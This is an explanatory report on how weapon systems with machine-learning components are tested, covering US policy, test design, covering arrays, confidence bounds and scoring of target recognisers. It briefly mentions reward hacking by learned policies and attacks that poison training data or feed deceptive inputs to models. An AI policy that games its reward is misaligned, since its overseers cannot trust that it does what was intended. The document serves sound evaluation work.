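# Testing and evaluating weapon systems that contain machine learning

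## What weapons testing assumes, and what a trained component changes

Before armed forces buy a weapon in quantity or send troops into combat with it, they test it to find out what it does, how reliably it does it and in what conditions it stops working. This kind of testing developed around machines whose behaviour engineers had designed and written down. Some weapons now contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, typically software that picks out vehicles in a camera image. Its developers ran a program on many labelled pictures of tanks and other things and adjusted it until its answers matched the labels, without ever writing a rule for what a tank looks like. Such a component can pass every trial and then fail in a scene slightly different from those in the trials, and the usual test methods do little to show where that will happen.

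### The stages of testing

Most public rules on the subject are American. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, divides weapons testing into developmental, operational and live-fire testing in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025).

Developmental testing gives engineers feedback on a design before production or deployment begins, so they can find faults while fixing them is still cheap. The contractor and the government each do part of it. For a missile, it might start with the seeker on a laboratory bench and end with guided flights against a target drone.

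Operational testing comes later, and the government alone runs it. It tests whether the system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions, usually by having ordinary soldiers or sailors use it on something like a real mission. Each service has its own organisation for this, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command or the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force. These organisations have traditionally tested weapons from the first small production batch, before full-rate production begins.

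Live-fire testing checks whether a system configured for combat survives being hit and whether a weapon does the damage it should. The name is misleading because many other tests also use live ammunition. The Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* guidance puts the main emphasis on vulnerability and casualties among the users. For systems with learned components, the government's test organisations must also include attacks on the model itself, such as corrupting its training data or feeding it deceptive inputs.

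Much of this testing happens on ranges, which are areas of land, sea or airspace that a military closes to outsiders so it can test weapons there. Radars, cameras and radio links record where the weapon and each target are throughout a test, and safety staff keep people out of the area the weapon could reach. Testers can control and measure events on a range, but they can't vary the conditions much. A desert range has one kind of terrain, a limited stock of target vehicles and only the weather that occurs that week.

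Two offices under the Secretary of Defense oversee the services' testing. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees developmental testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees operational and live-fire testing and must approve the operational test plans of major programmes. In May 2025 the Secretary ordered the director's office to cut civilian staff and drop functions that were redundant or not required by law. A second order in November 2025 called for less test oversight across the department. GAO had finished its draft by then and did not assess the effect. Learned components now seem likely to get less outside scrutiny while the methods for testing them are still unsettled.

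The main American documents come from the Department of Defense, which uses the name Department of War in 2026 publications. The instructions, manuals and directive are binding, while the guidebooks are only advisory.

- *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2020) sets the general rules for test programmes, and the Department of War's *DoW Manual 5000.103, Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) still cites it as an authority.
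- *DoDI 5000.98* (2024) replaces the parts of that instruction on operational and live-fire testing.
- *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) applies those newer rules to autonomous systems and systems with AI.
- Companion manuals cover software (*DoD Manual 5000.96*, 2024), survivability and lethality (*DoDM 5000.99*, 2024) and the overall test plan (DoDM 5000.100, 2024).
- *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets policy for weapons that select targets, including how thoroughly the services must test them.
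- The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), the AI guidebook for short, advises government engineers on testing learned components.
- The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), or autonomy guidebook, deals with whole systems that act without continuous human control.

Less information is available outside the United States. A 2023 political declaration on military AI calls for rigorous testing throughout a system's life. By September 2025, 58 states had endorsed it, but Russia, China and India had not.

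### What the older practice takes for granted

Testers cannot try a weapon in every condition it will encounter, so they run a limited number of trials and infer how it will perform in other conditions. That inference depends on assumptions about how machines behave.

One assumption in weapons testing is that a system's behaviour follows written rules. Suppose a missile's warhead must stay safe until the missile has flown 500 metres. A tester can read that rule in the specification, find the code or circuit that carries it out, check what happens at 490 and 510 metres, and have good grounds for trusting it at other distances. In its AI guidebook, the Department of Defense describes AI built from hand-written rules as "just software" and sees no need for special test methods.

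A learned component has no such rule to read. Training produces numbers called parameters, hundreds of millions of them in some image-recognition models, and a single parameter generally has no clear meaning in terms of the task. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vision component that should recognise stop signs but instead responds to a certain shade of red, whatever the shape. Reading the code would not expose the fault, and neither would a test in which every red object happened to be a stop sign.

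Very large conventional programs can also be nearly impossible to analyse in full, as the autonomy guidebook acknowledges. But an engineer can usually trace a fault in a conventional program to particular lines and fix them. The usual fix for a learned component is more training, which may change its behaviour in situations unrelated to the fault.

Testers also rely on interpolation, which means estimating results between measured ones. If a gun is accurate at 10 kilometres and at 20, ballistics gives good reason to expect accuracy at 15. Design of experiments, the standard statistical method for planning trials, uses interpolation too. The planner picks a small, well-spread set of test points and fits a curve or surface to the results. This method requires the response to be continuous and the scatter at the tested points to limit the error between them.

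The performance of physical systems mostly changes smoothly between tested conditions. Where it changes abruptly, testers usually know from theory or long experience to look closely. For example, the behaviour of aircraft and shells changes abruptly near the speed of sound, and two-way voice communication degrades sharply as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. For most learned components, no theory predicts where such changes will occur. According to the Department of Defense, the limits of acceptable performance may occur intermittently throughout the operating conditions rather than at their edges. A recogniser that finds a truck at one kilometre and at three might miss it at two because, say, the truck's outline merges with a fence at that distance. Design of experiments can still give a fair picture of average performance, but it tends to overstate how predictable the system is and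 to miss the worst cases.

Weapons testing also assumes that engineers can list the ways a weapon fails. A battery dies, a fin jams, or a fuze does not arm. Each failure has a cause and often a measurable rate, so reliability engineers can work with figures such as the mean time between failures. But a recogniser can label a bus as a missile launcher without anything having broken, because its usual arithmetic gives the wrong answer for that input. Engineers can easily list the kinds of wrong output (a missed target, a report of a target that is absent, or a wrong label), but they cannot list the scenes that lead to them.

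Testers cannot try every combination of conditions an autonomous system might face. The Department of Defense estimates that there could be billions to trillions of them, once testers count such factors as sun angle, haze, vegetation, snow, passing traffic and enemy actions. Twenty factors with three settings each already make about 3.5 billion combinations, and a range running a hundred trials a day would need about 95,000 years to test them all.

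Older weapons faced the same variety of situations, but a human operator dealt with much of it. A gunner who saw a school bus where the target should have been could hold fire, even if no test plan had included a school bus. When the weapon identifies targets itself, testers also have to examine how well it copes with unexpected situations.

### Why a frozen model is still hard to predict

A trained model usually gives the same output each time it receives the same input, although many people believe otherwise. The model is a mathematical function, y = f(x, θ), where x is the input (for instance, the brightness of every pixel in an image), θ is the set of parameters, and y is the output. Freezing the model fixes θ. A frozen recogniser that processes the same stored image a thousand times will normally return the same label every time. Outputs can vary because some models draw random numbers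 as they run and some processors add figures in a varying order, but this is not the main reason learned components are hard to predict.

A recogniser typically computes a score for each possible label and reports the label with the highest score. If an image scores 0.51 for "tank" and 0.49 for "tractor", a disturbance that lowers the first score by 0.02 and raises the second by 0.02 changes the answer to "tractor". Even a wide margin doesn't guarantee a stable answer, because some models are brittle, meaning that a very small change in the input can change the output greatly.

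In the laboratory, a trained model gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, but testers on a range can't supply the same input twice. If a drone flies over a parked tank twice at the same height, by the second pass the sun has moved, there is a little more dust in the air, and the camera sits at a slightly different angle, so almost every pixel value has changed. This is why the Department of Defense warns of practical irreproducibility in testing.

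Testing a trained component is difficult because small differences in the scene can change its output, and nobody can list in advance all the scenes that will occur. Neither problem involves chance inside the model. A frozen model gives the same output for the same input, so testers can record the sensor data during a trial and replay a failure as often as they like.

### Learning in service and chance in training

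Some models keep adjusting their parameters while the system is in use, which engineers call online or dynamic learning. A test result then applies only to the version that was tested. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and adapts by avoiding brown surfaces, which might be sensible in a forest but disastrous on bare earth. A model can also lose nearly all of its original training as new experience overwrites it, a fault researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

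Sources disagree about how serious this problem is. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argue that systems able to learn in real time almost certainly could not go through the testing that militaries need before fielding a weapon lawfully. The autonomy guidebook is less categorical. It lists methods that may help, and it treats failing to use dynamic learning where it would have worked as a risk too. Lundgren and Wood seem to be right about weapons that select targets, at least for now, because none of the listed methods lets testers use a trial of the system's current parameters as evidence about its later ones. The problem is also narrower than public discussion suggests. Systems that learn in real time are not yet widespread, and a model that is retrained between missions and then frozen again is a new frozen model, which testers can examine like any other.

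Chance also enters during training. Developers commonly start from random parameters and present the examples in random order, so two training runs on identical data can produce different models. *DoD Manual 5000.101* requires operational testers to allow for this possibility. Two such models might have the same average score but fail on different images. A test result therefore applies only to the particular set of parameters tested, not to the design, the training data, or the next model trained the same way.

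### Recognising targets and choosing manoeuvres

The term "AI" covers too many kinds of system for one test method to suit them all. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism of one kind of military AI often doesn't apply to another. The most important distinction for testers is between two ways of training.

Supervised learning uses examples with known answers. Developers collect images, people label what is in them, and training adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs agree with the labels. Finding and classifying targets are supervised learning tasks. They suit testers fairly well because every image has a right answer, so testers can score the model one image at a time.

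Reinforcement learning suits tasks that require a sequence of choices, such as manoeuvring an aircraft against an opponent. The model tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a reward based on how well the whole attempt went, so no one has to label each turn of the aircraft as right or wrong. Training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation.

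Testing a policy is harder. Single actions are difficult to score because a turn that looks poor may set up a win ten seconds later. Each action also changes the situation that follows, so a small early difference can make two trials unfold quite differently. Training can also lead to reward hacking, in which the policy collects the reward without doing what the designers wanted. Methods for testing policies are less mature, and the official procedures reflect this. *DoD Manual 5000.101* concentrates on supervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for a later revision.

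A single weapon may combine supervised models, learned policies and a good deal of ordinary code. A drone, for example, could use a supervised model to recognise vehicles, a learned policy to dodge defences and hand-written rules to plan its route. Testers have to examine each part with a method that suits it, and then the whole system, because faults can arise from how the parts interact.

### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

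Whether a weapon is autonomous is a separate matter from whether it contains a learned component. Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ..." Such a weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only the "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

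These definitions are American. British doctrine in 2017 reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand higher-level intent, a standard strict enough that the United Kingdom could say it had no such weapons. In 2026, a United Nations group of experts agreed on a definition that broadly follows the American one but covers only lethal systems, meaning those that can engage a target in a way that results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood find this definition of lethal too broad, since debris from an intercepted missile can also kill people.

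None of these definitions requires machine learning, and weapons that select their own targets by older means have existed for decades. Lundgren and Wood include anti-radiation missiles, which home on radar transmitters, missile-defence interceptors and even landmines. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and attack radars without an operator from the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Landmines, which the American directive leaves out, show how little predictability guarantees by itself. An engineer can specify the weight that sets off a mine and test it thoroughly, but the mine still cannot distinguish a soldier from a farmer.

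In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, operators picked the final targets on their screens, but the drones carried computer vision that could identify targets and adjust the flight path after the radio link failed. The recogniser in such a weapon still needs testing even though an operator chooses the target, because the software has to keep tracking the chosen object.

The boundary can also depend on how a force decides to use the weapon. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as able to run a whole mission under supervision, yet in 2023 its chief executive described an operator making the final decision on each target. The phrase "specific target group" is also vague. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a particular formation of tanks that has scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If a drone then hunts down one of those tanks, it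 is unclear whether the operator or the drone selected the target. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review the directive within 90 days, which was a chance to settle this question. Until someone settles it, two testers could watch the same trial and disagree about whether the weapon did what its operator asked.

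## Choosing the test conditions and the number of trials

Even when everyone agrees on what a weapon should do, planners must still decide which conditions to test it in and how many runs to make. A run is one complete attempt at the task, such as one drone approach to a group of vehicles. Both decisions depend on the exact claim the trial has to support, and requirements are seldom written precisely enough to define that claim.

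### Turning a requirement into a measurable claim

The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook gives the example of a robot arm that must pick up a tool without hitting anything else. Engineers who don't specialise in autonomy tend to make one of two mistakes with such a requirement. Some write very detailed rules, which may conflict ("the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool") or leave gaps, since no list of objects to avoid can include everything the arm might encounter. Others leave the behaviour out of the requirements because they consider it untestable, which gives designers and testers almost nothing to work from.

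Plans for using a weapon have a similar weakness. They are written for people, so they leave out what a soldier would infer, such as that an ambulance visiting a supply depot is not a target. If a drone selects its own targets, the plan has to state such rules, and testers have to check that the drone follows them.

Suppose a requirement asks a drone to "reliably identify enemy armour and avoid civilian vehicles". A testable version might read: in scenes without a valid target, drawn from a stated mix of conditions, the drone begins an attack in at most 1% of runs, and the trial must show this with 95% confidence. A second claim has to limit missed targets, because a drone that never attacked anything would satisfy the first one perfectly. (On recorded data, testers score these two kinds of error with measures called precision and recall.)

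An error rate of 1% per run is very different from 1% per object. If a drone examines 200 civilian vehicles during a run and has a 1% chance of mistaking each one for a target, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%, assuming that the mistakes are independent.

### Listing the conditions and weighting them by harm

The planner next lists the factors that could change the system's behaviour and picks a few levels of each to test. The autonomy guidebook suggests weather, terrain, background clutter, enemy actions and friendly forces. For the drone, a short list might look like this.

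| Factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1 km | 2 km | 3 km |
| Light | Day | Dusk | Night |
| Air | Clear | Haze | Rain |
| Ground | Bare earth | Scrub | Built-up |
| Concealment | None | Partial | Camouflage net |
| Nearby non-targets | None | Civilian vehicles | Decoys |
| Viewing angle | Front | Side | Above |
| Radio interference | None | Weak | Strong |

Each level covers a good deal of variation. "Haze" could mean visibility of eight kilometres or of two, so testers should also record the measured value in each run. Otherwise nobody can work out why the drone failed on one hazy morning and succeeded on another.

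Some errors do far more harm than others. Missing a tank may make the mission fail, while attacking a bus kills civilians. The US Department of Defense's manual on operational testing of AI systems requires test strategies to draw on an assessment of the mission's risks and an assessment of how much testing the risk calls for. For the drone, this would mean running more trials on scenes with civilian vehicles than on differences in viewing angle, even if both affected accuracy equally.

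A simple random sample of missions will include few examples of rare conditions. If civilian vehicles stand near the target area in 2% of expected missions, 300 randomly chosen runs will include about six such scenes. Six runs without an error would still be compatible with an error rate as high as 39% in those scenes, by the calculation explained below. The planner therefore needs a separate block of runs for them, with its own error limit.

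Range conditions limit which tests planners can arrange. Testers can move a decoy between runs, but they can't make it rain. The autonomy guidebook tells planners to note such limits before they draw up the test matrix, the table that lists every run and its conditions. If all the night runs fall in the second week, after a software change, testers can't separate the effect of darkness from that of the software change.

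### Designed experiments and covering arrays

Eight factors at three levels make 3^8 = 6,561 combinations. At a hundred runs a day, testing each combination once would take 66 days.

Starting from easy conditions and changing one factor at a time takes only 17 runs, but it misses interactions, where two factors together have an effect that neither has alone. For example, a recogniser might work in haze by day and in clear air at dusk, but fail in haze at dusk.

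A designed experiment changes several factors at once, in a pattern that lets an analyst separate their effects. In a 2012 training course, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) taught its staff to judge such plans by their breadth of coverage, confidence level and power (the chance of detecting a real effect).

The size of the experiment depends on which effects the planner wants to estimate. For the probability of an error, p, analysts often fit a formula of this kind:

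log(p / (1 − p)) = constant + effects of single factors + effects of pairs of factors

With eight factors at three levels each, describing the effects of single factors takes 16 numbers, and describing the effects of pairs takes another 112. With the constant, that makes 129 numbers to estimate, which requires at least 129 runs. In practice, a trial scored by pass or fail needs many more, because each result contains little information. A measured quantity such as miss distance contains more, so testers should record one wherever they can.

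Combinatorial testing aims lower. It tries to provoke failures without estimating how much each factor contributes, and it needs far fewer runs. In the pairwise form, every level of each factor appears at least once with every level of every other factor. Take three factors with two levels each: day or night, clear air or haze, open ground or clutter. Four of the eight possible runs include every pair:

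- day, clear, open
- day, haze, clutter
- night, clear, clutter
- night, haze, open

The fourth run will reveal a fault that makes the recogniser fail whenever night and haze coincide, but none of the four runs will reveal one that occurs only when clutter is also present.

Mathematicians call such a plan a covering array, and its strength is the number of factors in each combination it covers. For eight factors at three levels, Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues give 13 as the smallest possible number of runs for pairwise coverage (*On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays*, 2019). Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues had already found by computer search that no 12-run plan exists (*Covering and radius-covering arrays*, 2010). They also constructed larger plans that cover combinations of three and four factors.

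| Combinations covered | Number to cover | Runs in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 252 | 13 (smallest possible) |
| Every three | 1,512 | 42 (best known in 2010) |
| Every four | 5,670 | 141 (best known in 2010) |
| All eight | 6,561 | 6,561 |

Pairwise testing needs few runs because each run covers many pairs of settings at once. A run with eight factors covers 28 pairs. Adding factors increases the number of runs only slightly. Ten factors at three levels each have 59,049 possible combinations, but Kokkala and colleagues list 14 runs as the minimum needed to cover every pair.

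For most other sizes, the smallest possible plan is unknown, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Testers can download ready-made plans from NIST's library. Grömping reports in *Covering Arrays for Practitioners* that the library holds 21,964 plans, though some are substantially larger than the smallest known equivalents. A smaller plan is worth looking for when each run uses up a target drone.

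Thirteen runs are very few for a weapon, and pairwise testing has two weaknesses that matter particularly for learned components. First, the plan leaves most three-way combinations untried. Each run contains 56 of them, so 13 runs can include at most 728 of the 1,512. This is often acceptable for ordinary software, because experience suggests that most faults depend on only a few input values. A recogniser may not behave this way, since its failure might depend on distance, sun angle, background and vehicle colour all at once.

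The other weakness is that many pairs appear in only one run. A single run is certain to reveal a fault only if the fault appears every time its conditions occur together. Suppose haze at dusk raises the error rate to 30%. A single run in those conditions has a 70% chance of succeeding, and if it does, the tester will record the pair as safe. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, the tester needs nine runs in haze at dusk. Running the whole 13-run plan nine times would test every pair at least nine times, but it would take 117 runs.

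Testing at fixed levels can also miss problems between those levels, because testers can't safely interpolate a learned component's behaviour. Simulators partly solve this, since they can set distance or sun angle to any value. A Department of Defense (2025) guidebook on modelling and simulation covers space-filling designs, which spread runs across the whole range of each factor.

### Measuring coverage

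Testers often inherit data that nobody collected to a plan, such as old range footage. They can still measure how much it covers. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* points out that any set of tests covers some proportion of the possible combinations. The calculation is simple:

coverage = combinations present in the test set / all valid combinations

Combinations that cannot occur, such as bright sunlight at midnight, are not valid. A test set that contained 189 of the drone's 252 pairs would have pairwise coverage of 75%.

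Two test sets with complete pairwise coverage may still differ in quality. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) reviews measures that can distinguish them. One is the share of three-way combinations that each set also includes, which a planner could use to choose between two 13-run plans.

A learned component raises a further question, which is how far its training data match the conditions of use. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) sets out a measure for this called set difference combinatorial coverage:

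set difference = combinations found in use but absent from training / all combinations found in use

A value of 0 means that the training data included every combination found in use, and 1 means that it included none. If images from the field contain 240 pairs of conditions and 36 of those never appeared in training, the value is 36/240, or 0.15. Those 36 pairs are a sensible place to look for errors. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) uses the measure to anticipate where a classifier will make errors. The American manual on operational testing suggests similar checks of whether a test set is adequate, such as comparing the test data with the training data, and the combinations in the data with those in the field.

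High coverage can mislead because it is measured only against the planner's list of factors. If nobody thought of mud on the camera lens, a test set can reach 100% coverage without a single image taken through a muddy lens.

Coverage also doesn't measure how often each condition occurs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows the consequence with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures measures 94% accuracy, while a colleague with the opposite mix measures 86%. In Germany, which has about three dogs for every four cats, the program would be right 90.7% of the time. Either tester could have found that figure by weighting the separate results for cats and dogs by the real proportions.

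Wiesbrock concludes that testers cannot validly judge a learned system by combinatorial selection unless they also know how often the conditions occur. The proposed alternative, developed for driverless trains, starts with a structured list of everything the train could encounter. The modeller adds how common each item is and how the items depend on one another, as snow depends on the season. Software then calculates the probability of each combination and draws test cases in those proportions.

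The objection is right that the failure rate across a covering array's runs doesn't estimate the failure rate in use, because the array gives rain and clear air roughly equal shares even where it hardly ever rains. But covering arrays are still useful for finding failures, and a trial can include both these runs and runs that match expected conditions if analysts keep the results separate. The railway method is also harder to apply to weapons, because an armed force can't count how often conditions will occur in a future war the way a railway can count its foggy mornings. The enemy will also try to create the conditions in which the weapon performs worst. A cautious planner would calculate the failure rate for several plausible mixes of conditions and report the worst result alongside the expected one.

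### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose the drone makes n runs without an error. If its true error rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving for p gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a drone makes no wrongful attacks in 30 test runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of wrongful attacks is 9.5%. A drone with that error rate would still have a 5% chance of completing all 30 runs without an error. For larger trials, the bound is close to 3/n, where n is the number of runs.

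"95% confidence" means that if testers used the procedure on many systems whose true error rate was exactly at the limit, they would wrongly pass at most 5% of them. It does not mean that a particular system has a 95% chance of being acceptable. Working out that chance would require a judgement about how likely good and bad systems were before the trial.

To support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is 1% or less, the tester needs n trials without an error, where (0.99)^n is no more than 0.05. The smallest such n is 299. For a limit of one error in a thousand, the tester would need 2,995 trials without an error.

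A plan may also allow for an error. The chance of at most one error in n runs is

(1 − p)^n + n·p·(1 − p)^(n − 1)

With p = 0.01, the probability of at most one error first falls to 5% or below at 473 runs. Allowing two errors takes 628 runs. The plans that allow zero, one and two errors all give the same protection against accepting a bad system, but they differ greatly in how often they reject a good one.

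| Errors allowed | Runs needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

A drone with half the permitted error rate would fail the 299-run test nearly four times out of five. The shortest test is therefore a poor choice unless the developer expects the system to be much better than required.

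Testers must decide before testing how many errors to permit. Suppose they plan 299 runs with no errors permitted, see one error, and then extend the test to 473 runs, with one error permitted. A system with a true error rate of 1% now has two chances to pass, and its overall probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

Some reports calculate their bounds differently. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, says that 20 successes in 20 trials show a success rate of at least 83.2%. The formula above would give 86.1%. The survey's figure is lower because it uses a two-sided interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one. The survey also warns that a difference between success rates of 60% and 70% over 20 trials may be due to chance.

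### When runs resemble one another

These counts are valid only if the runs are independent, and runs on a test range rarely are. Runs on the same day share the same sunlight, dust and terrain, and often the same parked vehicles. If the drone copes with the first approach, it will probably cope with the next, so the second run adds less evidence than an independent run would. *Physical AI* notes that robot trials can become correlated when they share a setup or an operator, or when the robot operates continuously.

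Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. Let m be the number of runs on each site-day, which is one day at one place, and let ρ be the correlation between runs on the same site-day. If ρ is 0, the runs are unrelated, and if it is 1, they all turn out alike. Then

effective number of runs = total runs / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose a trial consists of 300 error-free runs, 30 on each of 10 site-days, and the correlation between runs on the same site-day is 0.2. The divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8, so the 300 runs provide about as much information as 44 independent ones. The upper bound on the error rate rises from 1% to about 6.6%.

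Adding runs on the same ten days hardly helps, because the effective number of runs can't exceed 10/0.2 = 50, which gives a bound of 5.8% at best. Spreading the original 300 runs over 60 site-days, with five runs on each, gives 167 effective runs and a bound of 1.8%. To reach a bound of 1% at 30 runs a day, the testers would need 68 site-days. Runs in new places and weather and with new vehicles add more information than extra passes over the same scene, although each move takes time and money.

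The correction is approximate when a trial produces no errors, because the correlation alone doesn't determine how likely an error-free trial is. If errors cluster on bad days, with about a quarter of days bad and an error rate of 25% on each, a direct calculation gives a bound of 6.5%, very close to the corrected figure. If daily error rates vary more gradually (following a beta distribution, a common model for rates), the same correlation gives a bound of only 3.3%. The higher bound seems safer for a recogniser, since a particular combination of light and background can affect a whole day's runs.

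The correlation between runs is hard to measure when no run fails, because the pass-or-fail results then contain no information about whether failures cluster. Planners have to take a value from earlier trials or measure something that varies even when the drone succeeds, such as the score the recogniser gives to the correct label. If scores from the same day tend to be high or low together, the runs are not independent.

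### Stopping a trial early

A trial with a fixed number of runs can waste money. If a drone attacks two civilian cars in the first hour, few people would want to complete all 628 runs. Sequential testing lets testers stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. They set the stopping rules beforehand so that checking the results repeatedly doesn't raise the risk of a wrong decision.

The classic method comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. Suppose the testers want to accept a drone whose error rate is 0.1% and reject one whose rate is 1%, with a risk of about 5% for each mistake. They keep a running score that compares the two rates. Each error adds ln(0.01/0.001), or about 2.303, and each clean run adds ln(0.99/0.999), or about −0.00905. They accept the drone when the score falls to −2.944, which is ln(0.05/0.95), and reject it when the score reaches +2.944.

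Under these rules, the drone passes after 326 runs without an error. If it makes one error along the way, it needs 581 runs to pass. If it makes two errors within the first 185 runs, it fails and the trial ends. The plan with a fixed number of runs would need 628 to keep both risks within 5%. A drone with a true error rate of 0.1% has about a 72% chance of passing after 326 runs.

*Physical AI* describes a newer sequential test that compares two robot policies in 10 to 50 trials each. The test needed up to 32% fewer trials than the alternatives to reach the same accuracy and power.

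Sequential testing is difficult if analysts need a week to go through the recordings, because they have to score each run before the next decision. Correlated runs are also a danger, since several easy days at the start could bring the score to the acceptance line before the drone has been tested in bad weather. Testers can guard against this by requiring a minimum number of site-days and a full set of high-harm scenes before acceptance.

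Detecting a small difference takes many runs, even with an efficient sequential test. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) calculates the fewest runs, on average, that any such test could need. In one case, where the reference rate is 45% and the assessor wants to rule out a rate one percentage point higher, the minimum is about 22,942 runs. The assessment had allotted 40. The minimum grows with the inverse square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs.

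The paper adds that a stricter statistical test cannot constrain an attacker who acts only after the assessment ends. For a weapon, the attacker could be an enemy that studies captured drones and then repaints its trucks. The upper bound from the trial applies only to trucks that look as they did on the range.

### Pooling simulated and live results

Few programmes can afford hundreds of live runs over dozens of site-days, but a simulator can produce thousands of runs overnight. Bayesian statistics can combine the two. The analyst starts with a prior, a curve showing how plausible each error rate seems before the trial, and updates it with each result. The autonomy guidebook recommends this approach for using earlier knowledge.

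Deciding how much weight to give a simulated run is difficult. Suppose a drone completes 30 live runs and 10,000 simulated runs without an error. An analyst initially treats every error rate as equally plausible and counts each simulated run as a fraction f of a live run, for a total of N = 30 + 10,000f. The error rate then has a 95% probability of lying below 1 − 0.05^(1/(N + 1)).

| Weight of one simulated run | Simulated runs count as | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
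|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 live runs | 9.2% |
| 0.001 | 10 live runs | 7.0% |
| 0.01 | 100 live runs | 2.3% |
| 1 | 10,000 live runs | 0.03% |

The live evidence is the same in every row. The limit ranges from 9.2% to 0.03% solely because of the weight the analyst chose.

Pooling is still worthwhile if the analyst can defend the weight given to simulated runs. The best support is a record of how well the simulator predicted earlier live results, which is part of validating it. The analyst should fix the weight before the live runs begin and show how the answer changes with other weights. If the drone then fails live in conditions where the simulator predicted success, the analyst has to lower the weight. Simulated runs from an automated search for failures should be left out of the pool, because the search is designed to pick scenes in which errors are likely.

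### Pooling results across model versions

Developers may retrain a recogniser every few weeks, and most programmes could not carry out 299 live runs without a failure for each version. The versions have much in common, including the camera, the airframe and most of the training data. If five versions in a row have performed well at night, it seems wasteful to ignore those results when testing the sixth.

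The argument against pooling results across versions is that a retrained recogniser is a different model, so good results from one version don't show that the next is free of a new fault. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with AI agents that plan and act for command staffs. An agent that keeps a memory changes from week to week even if nobody updates it, so test evidence about it can go out of date unnoticed. The paper proposes setting conditions under which the evidence expires and naming someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. A frozen recogniser doesn't drift like this, but a rule that evidence expires at each retraining would work well for it.

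Replaying recorded sensor data through the old and new versions compares them directly without new flights. Only the scenes on which they disagree help show which is better. Suppose they disagree on 12 of 300 recorded scenes, and the new version is right on nine of those and the old one on three. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time. (This is McNemar's test.) The apparent improvement could easily be luck, and the three scenes that only the new version got wrong need attention either way.

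The case against pooling old and new test runs seems stronger where an error could cause a wrong engagement. Results for unchanged hardware can still count in full, and testers can use old failures to decide where to look first. But when estimating the retrained recogniser's error rate, it is safer to start by giving the old runs no weight, and to add some only if earlier retrainings left performance in the high-harm scenes unchanged.

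## Testing the trained model on recorded data

Testers can examine a recogniser long before it goes into a weapon by running it on stored images, radar returns or radio signals and comparing its outputs with the known correct labels. A computer can score thousands of images in minutes, and testers can repeat the test whenever they like. But the scores are of little use unless the test data was kept out of training and resembles what the weapon will encounter.

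### Scoring the answers

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 images, 100 of which show a tank. For each image the model either reports a tank or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. A confusion matrix is a table showing how many images had each outcome.

| | Model reports a tank | Model reports no tank |
|---|---|---|
| Tank in the image | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) |
| No tank in the image | 45 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) |

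The model is right on 945 images, which is an accuracy of 94.5%. That sounds good, but a model that never reported a tank would score 90%. Testers therefore calculate other figures as well:

- precision, the share of reported tanks that are real: 90/135, or 67%
- recall, the share of real tanks that the model reports: 90/100, or 90%
- false alarm rate, the share of tankless images in which it reports a tank: 45/900, or 5%

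Precision depends on the mix of images, so the 67% would not hold in a live scene with more non-targets.

The model reports a tank when its score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold usually reduces false alarms but increases missed tanks. Some studies combine precision and recall into one number, F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.77 here. The Department of Defense points out in its AI guidebook that F1 weights precision and recall equally, which is wrong for most missions. For a weapon that selects its own targets, recall at a fixed false alarm rate seems more useful.

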